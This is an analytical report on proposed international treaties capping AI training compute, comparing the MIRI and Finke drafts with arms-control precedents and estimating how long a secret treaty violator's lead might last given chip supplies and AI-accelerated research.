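Several researchers have drafted or outlined AI agreements. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed draft comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) concentrates on how such an agreement should end. The table compares the MIRI and Finke proposals with the agreement Daley imagines.

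| | MIRI draft | Finke's outline | Daley's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | A compute cap that parties can raise | No undeclared training above a threshold |
| Penalties for violation | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, force as a last resort | Mainly damage to reputation | Penalties agreed in advance |
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Not specified |
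| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | Four months | Not specified |

Under the MIRI draft, a government accused of a violation has five days to explain itself. Its accuser can also ask for an inspection, and once the agreement's governing council approves, the host must open the site within 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and it could order an inspection only if both agreed. Either could therefore block inspections of its own sites, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed a complaint about germ weapons in the Security Council. The draft reduces this weakness by placing inspectors permanently at declared data centres and by letting both countries use their own intelligence services. But a violator would probably put a forbidden project at an undeclared site, where the veto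 would matter most.

If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the draft would let a party sabotage or bomb facilities used to develop superintelligence, without waiting for the council's approval. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case the target was a weaker country without nuclear weapons. The United States held back from bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, and it would have far more reason to hold back from attacking China.

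The draft's rules on withdrawal are stricter than those in any of the historical treaties. During the 12-month notice period, the withdrawing state would have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It would still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge finding no close precedent for this. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, but they left these out of the draft.

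These rules would stop a withdrawing state from doing what Japan did in the 1930s, when it used the notice period to design larger ships. But a state that wants to leave because it feels threatened is unlikely to disarm first. It might ignore the notice period, as North Korea did in 2003, or stay in the agreement and cheat, as Russia did with its missile. Scher and colleagues themselves cite North Korea as a state that withdrew and accepted the sanctions that followed.

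The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could build up enough capacity to break out quickly. The naval treaties set no such limit on shipyards, and American shipyards later far outbuilt Japan's. But a limit on chip production would reduce the reserve capacity of compliant states too, so they might take longer to catch up with a violator that had hidden enough chips.

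Finke expects to rely on reputation because he assumes no party could switch off another's chips. He proposes that a new organisation spend the five years working out when it would be safe to relax the cap. He bases the four months' notice on the possibility that a country outside the agreement suddenly becomes able to compete. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so signatories would need to be free to respond within that time.

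Short notice would also help a signatory that had prepared to leave, as it helped the Soviet Union in 1961. Finke sees a similar danger in a fixed term, because AI companies that expect the cap to end could prepare beforehand. Japan did this when it timed ships for completion in 1937.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could compete, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is a poor precedent because it allowed withdrawal, and Japan withdrew. Without a legal way to leave, Japan might have stayed and cheated more, or left without giving two years' notice.

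### Doubts about the comparison with weapons

Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief and then help with a cyberattack, with no change an inspector could see. In the journal version of their paper, they disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.

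The objection is strongest against rules on how people use AI. The germ weapons ban has the same problem because it also depends on purpose. A compute cap avoids part of the problem by limiting large training runs whatever their purpose, and the data centres these runs need are easier to find than a flask of anthrax. The objection also weakens Dodge and Hochberg's use of history, because if AI differs so much from weapons, German and Soviet cheating is weaker evidence of what China would gain.

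Daley accepts arms control as a guide to how limits can be verified, but not to whether states will want them. Some nuclear agreements worked because neither side could escape destruction in a war. If the winner of an AI race could gain a lasting monopoly, the leader would have much less reason to stop. None of the historical cases tests this, because no state in them expected a permanent monopoly. The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945, which lasted only four years.

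Mahmood (2026) writes in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that arms control has succeeded only between equals, and that Washington now wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing. The claim about equals is too strong. The Washington treaty allowed Japan 60 per cent of the American battleship tonnage and lasted almost 15 years. The United States also had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union when both signed the 1963 test ban.

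Unequal terms can still weaken an agreement over time. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Japan's experience supports this, because Japan left a treaty that suited its interests out of resentment at the 60 per cent ratio. Salib wants the United States to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. That threat would have to be credible, unlike the American threat in 1935 to outbuild Japan.

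### What governments have agreed by late 2026

No binding international cap on training compute exists, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement requires political will that governments do not yet have. China and the United States have begun to discuss AI, including during President Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had announced regular talks and a channel for dealing with AI incidents.

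After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) includes secure channels between senior officials among the early steps towards a treaty, well before any limit on training. Neither the United States nor China currently has an international commitment that training a larger model would break.

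## How long a head start would last under an AI compute cap

If a violator trained a model with four times the compute a cap permitted, it would lead a compliant rival by roughly four to eleven months. That estimate assumes that the rival has plenty of chips and that the violator's better AI does not help it pull further ahead.

### Chips as reserve capacity

Reserve capacity for AI means chips, the factories that make them, and the data centres and electricity to run them, as it meant shipyards and steel in the naval race. The United States has far more chips than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China makes itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 per cent, measured in electrical power, and assumes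 it will reach 15 per cent by 2031. The United States also has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

The gap in new chips is even wider. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022) in 2026, and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000. Huawei's main bottleneck is fast memory. If it had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

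The American supply of AI chips is less secure than American shipbuilding was in 1941, when the shipyards were in the United States. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so a war over Taiwan could cut off Nvidia's supply. China would suffer too, and Epoch AI rates it 2.7 times as exposed to such shocks as the United States. New factories take years to build, and CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) finds that chip production already limits how fast companies can add compute.

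For the first year or two after a cap ended, each side would depend mostly on the chips it already had. This would favour the United States more than the naval race did, because most of the ships it needed in 1941 were still on order. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute does not go to the leading AI developers, so a government in a hurry could move many chips from other work to training.

### What a state could prepare lawfully

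Under a cap on training compute alone, a state could lawfully study new methods on small models, design larger ones and collect data for the day the cap ended. It could also build data centres for other uses.

Improving data may be the most useful of these preparations. Epoch AI suggests that most of the recent gains in efficiency may come from better data rather than cleverer algorithms. Better data includes filtered text, examples written by other models, and practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. Much of this work requires people and time more than large training runs.

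Small experiments are a less reliable guide to which designs will work in a large model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) trained small models of older and newer designs and compared how much compute each needed. At 10¹⁵ FLOP the newer design was about six times as efficient as the older one, and with 30 times as much compute it was 26 times as efficient. A laboratory that could run only the smaller test would have missed most of the gain. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the paper extrapolates to 10²³. A University of Chicago team whose work Epoch AI published similarly found from past research that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

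If this is right, a violator gets a better model and also learns which methods work above the cap, much as the Soviet Union learned from exploding bombs too large to test underground. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would still allow a great deal of research, since it is a million times the compute used in the largest of those AI experiments.

A cap on training also leaves everyone another way to make their models more capable. Daley points out that a finished model can gain new abilities by using more compute on each answer, without a new training run.

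The 12 months' notice in the MIRI draft would make all these preparations less valuable, because a compliant state could plan its own large training run before the cap ended.

### How large a secret violation could be

The possible size of a violation depends on how low the cap is. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40 per cent of that. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI limit, would take 1,000 chips about a month. A run four times as large would take about 1,300 chips three months.

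That is a small number compared with the chips already outside official channels. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's AI compute. Epoch AI relies partly on indictments and press investigations, and it excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Some of the smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, and nobody knows how many a government could gather in one place.

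A much higher cap would be harder to exceed by the same factor. A cap 500 times the MIRI limit would be about the size of the largest training runs of 2025, and a fourfold violation would take some 650,000 chips running for three months. The violator would need eight sites the size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the centre draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion.

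A low cap therefore makes a large violation easier, but the violator gains less from it at first. A state that used 100 times the MIRI limit would still use about a fifth as much compute as the largest runs of 2025. The violator would need better methods to surpass the models from those runs, unless governments had also destroyed those models.

Other governments would probably have a fair chance of discovering a very large violation. Daley calls a leading training run a "reasonably visible industrial event" because it needs so many chips running together and so much power. For smaller violations, the nuclear record is mixed. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems. An earlier system that focused on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although the states involved had not finished a weapon by the time their programmes were discovered or abandoned.

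### Turning extra compute into months

To convert a compute advantage into time, it helps to use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that the violator has trained a model with *k* times the permitted compute, using the same methods as its rival. When the cap ends, the rival's effective compute starts to grow by a factor of *g* a year. After *t* years the rival has *g*ᵗ times what the cap allowed, and it can match the violator's model when *g*ᵗ = *k*. Solving for *t* and converting to months gives

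lead in months = 12 × log(*k*) / log(*g*)

With four times the permitted compute and tenfold growth, the lead is 12 × 0.60 / 1, or about seven months.

Estimates of how fast AI compute is growing vary a lot, mainly because researchers disagree about algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year and calls this conservative. It estimates that the physical compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of new chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The leading companies' compute has grown faster than that because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips, which they cannot do indefinitely.

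*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has one of the lowest estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency, 2.1-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold by comparing what it costs to run models of equal ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds about sixfold overall and ninefold among the most advanced models, with a range from 3 to 40. The table combines low, middle and high estimates and gives the lead in months.

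| Yearly growth in effective compute | Twice the cap | 4 times | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (chips 2.5, methods 2.1) | 5 | 10 | 17 | 34 |
| 10-fold (*From AGI to ASI*) | 4 | 7 | 12 | 24 |
| 25-fold (chips 4, methods 6) | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| 50-fold (chips 5, methods 10) | 2 | 4 | 7 | 14 |

A violator that uses 100 times the compute allowed by the cap gets only twice the lead of one that uses ten times the cap. But even at the fastest growth rate, using 100 times the cap gives a lead of more than a year. A violation that large is most plausible when the cap is low.

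The compliant state also needs time to train its first large model. One month to prepare and three to train is a reasonable assumption if the data centres already exist. If growth starts only after those four months, a fourfold violation gives the violator a lead of about eleven months.

A compliant state with many chips could catch up sooner, because it would not have to increase its compute gradually. On paper, even the Horinger site could complete a run of four times the MIRI limit in a day and a half. A state with larger data centres could make its first run far bigger than the violator's. That run would take about four months, and the state would match the violator's old model as soon as it finished. A state that had to build a data centre first would need at least four more months, judging by the fastest construction so far.

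The violator would keep working while the compliant state tried to catch up. If both sides' effective compute grew tenfold a year after the cap ended, the compliant state would stay seven months behind. It can catch up only by growing faster, and the time this takes in years is log(*k*) divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the two annual growth factors. If the compliant state grows tenfold a year and the violator fivefold, catching up takes two years. If the violator grows eightfold, it takes about six.

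Current chip shares suggest that a compliant United States could overtake a Chinese violator fairly soon. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so if each country put the same share of its chips into one long run, the American run would be about seven times larger. If the United States were the violator, China would have no such reserve of chips and might never catch up. The historical cases cannot show what would happen then, because the United States was the richer side in all of them.

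### The gap between developers today

Seven months is a long time at the current pace of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. A seven-month lead is therefore about two doublings, so the violator's model could handle tasks about four times as long as its rival's could. An eleven-month lead is about three doublings, so the tasks could be about eight times as long.

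The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human completion times were systematically wrong.

A fourfold violation would give a lead similar to or somewhat longer than the one the best companies already have over their closest followers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a convenient measure of the followers' lag. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

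That gap is shorter than China's shortage of chips would suggest. With tenfold annual growth, a sevenfold difference in compute should give a lead of about ten months. National chip shares are only a crude guide to what a single developer uses for training, but the shorter gap fits other evidence that followers need less compute than leaders to make the same progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls about 60-fold a year. At that rate, a follower could make up a fourfold disadvantage in about four months without more chips. The 60-fold estimate is rough because it depends on the weights the analyst chose for different levels of capability.

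These comparisons probably understate how hard it would be to catch up with a secret violator. They cover only public models, and Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the leading companies have better models they have not released. Followers can also learn from public models through distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger one's output. In one early case, the smaller model kept 97 per cent of the original's capabilities using 3 per cent of the compute. Rivals could not do this with a model that a violator kept hidden.

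### How AI differs from ships and warheads

A state could secretly use an AI model every day to write software, plan experiments or search for weaknesses in other countries' networks. By contrast, the Soviet Union could have used its germ weapons only in a war, and Japan had to put its battleships to sea. AI companies already use unreleased models in their own research, and Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. Still, a violator could not use a hidden model to deter anyone or sell access to it, and a cyberattack beyond its known abilities might make others suspicious.

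A spy can also steal a trained model, because it is a set of computer files. The thief doesn't need the compute to train it, so a successful theft could end a violator's lead in a day. A state tempted to break the cap could steal its rival's best model instead. Running a stolen model still takes chips, and a state with more chips can run more copies, so theft would help a compliant state with many chips more than a violator with few.

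Better training methods spread faster than ships because they need no factory. Engineers can use them on chips they already have once they have adapted their software. If a method leaks or a rival discovers it independently, the advantage passes to whoever has the most chips.

### Whether a short lead could last

AI can help improve AI, so a violator might use its better model to speed up its research and widen its lead. The leader in the naval race had no such advantage, because its ships did not help it build more ships. If a violator did widen its lead this way, the historical pattern of richer states catching up would be a poor guide to how long the lead would last.

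The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of well-defined tasks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Growth in training compute did not explain the change. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

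The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its existence. Lorica notes that other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. That drop might mean that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Outsiders cannot easily decide between these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

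A faster pace of research does not by itself make a lead permanent. Suppose a violator's model doubles the pace of its research, so that its effective compute grows 100-fold a year instead of tenfold. A rival with similar resources that reached the same level seven months later would gain the same speed-up and remain seven months behind. However, the gap in effective compute between them would be 16-fold instead of fourfold.

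The gap would keep growing if the pace of progress kept rising, which depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next. Researchers express this as the return to research effort, which equals one if doubling all the research done so far also doubles algorithmic efficiency. If the return is above one and AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, even with a fixed stock of chips. Progress slows down again if the return is below one. Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides of one. Faster recent progress suggests a higher value, but if much of that progress came from training on more compute, the estimates overstate how much research contributed.

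In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. He thinks the METR findings show that the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. They also count against the view that more labour is useless without more compute, because progress roughly doubled without any acceleration in compute growth. A shortage of chips for experiments could still slow research later, and he concludes that whether the loop sustains itself "could go either way". Even if it doesn't, he expects fully automated AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

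Other evidence suggests that full automation is some way off. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Research also requires judgement about what to try. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful. Automation also might not remove every delay. A report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that millions of AI researchers would be hard to use well, because someone has to divide the work among them and combine the results.

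Current evidence better supports a faster race than a permanent lead. But a self-sustaining loop is plausible enough that a government could not safely assume it would catch up, particularly if its rival automated AI research first. The loop would need chips to run the AI researchers and test their ideas. A violator with a small hidden stock could run few researchers and few tests, and once the cap ended, a compliant state with seven times the compute could run far more researchers of its own. A permanent lead is therefore most plausible if the violator already has the most chips.
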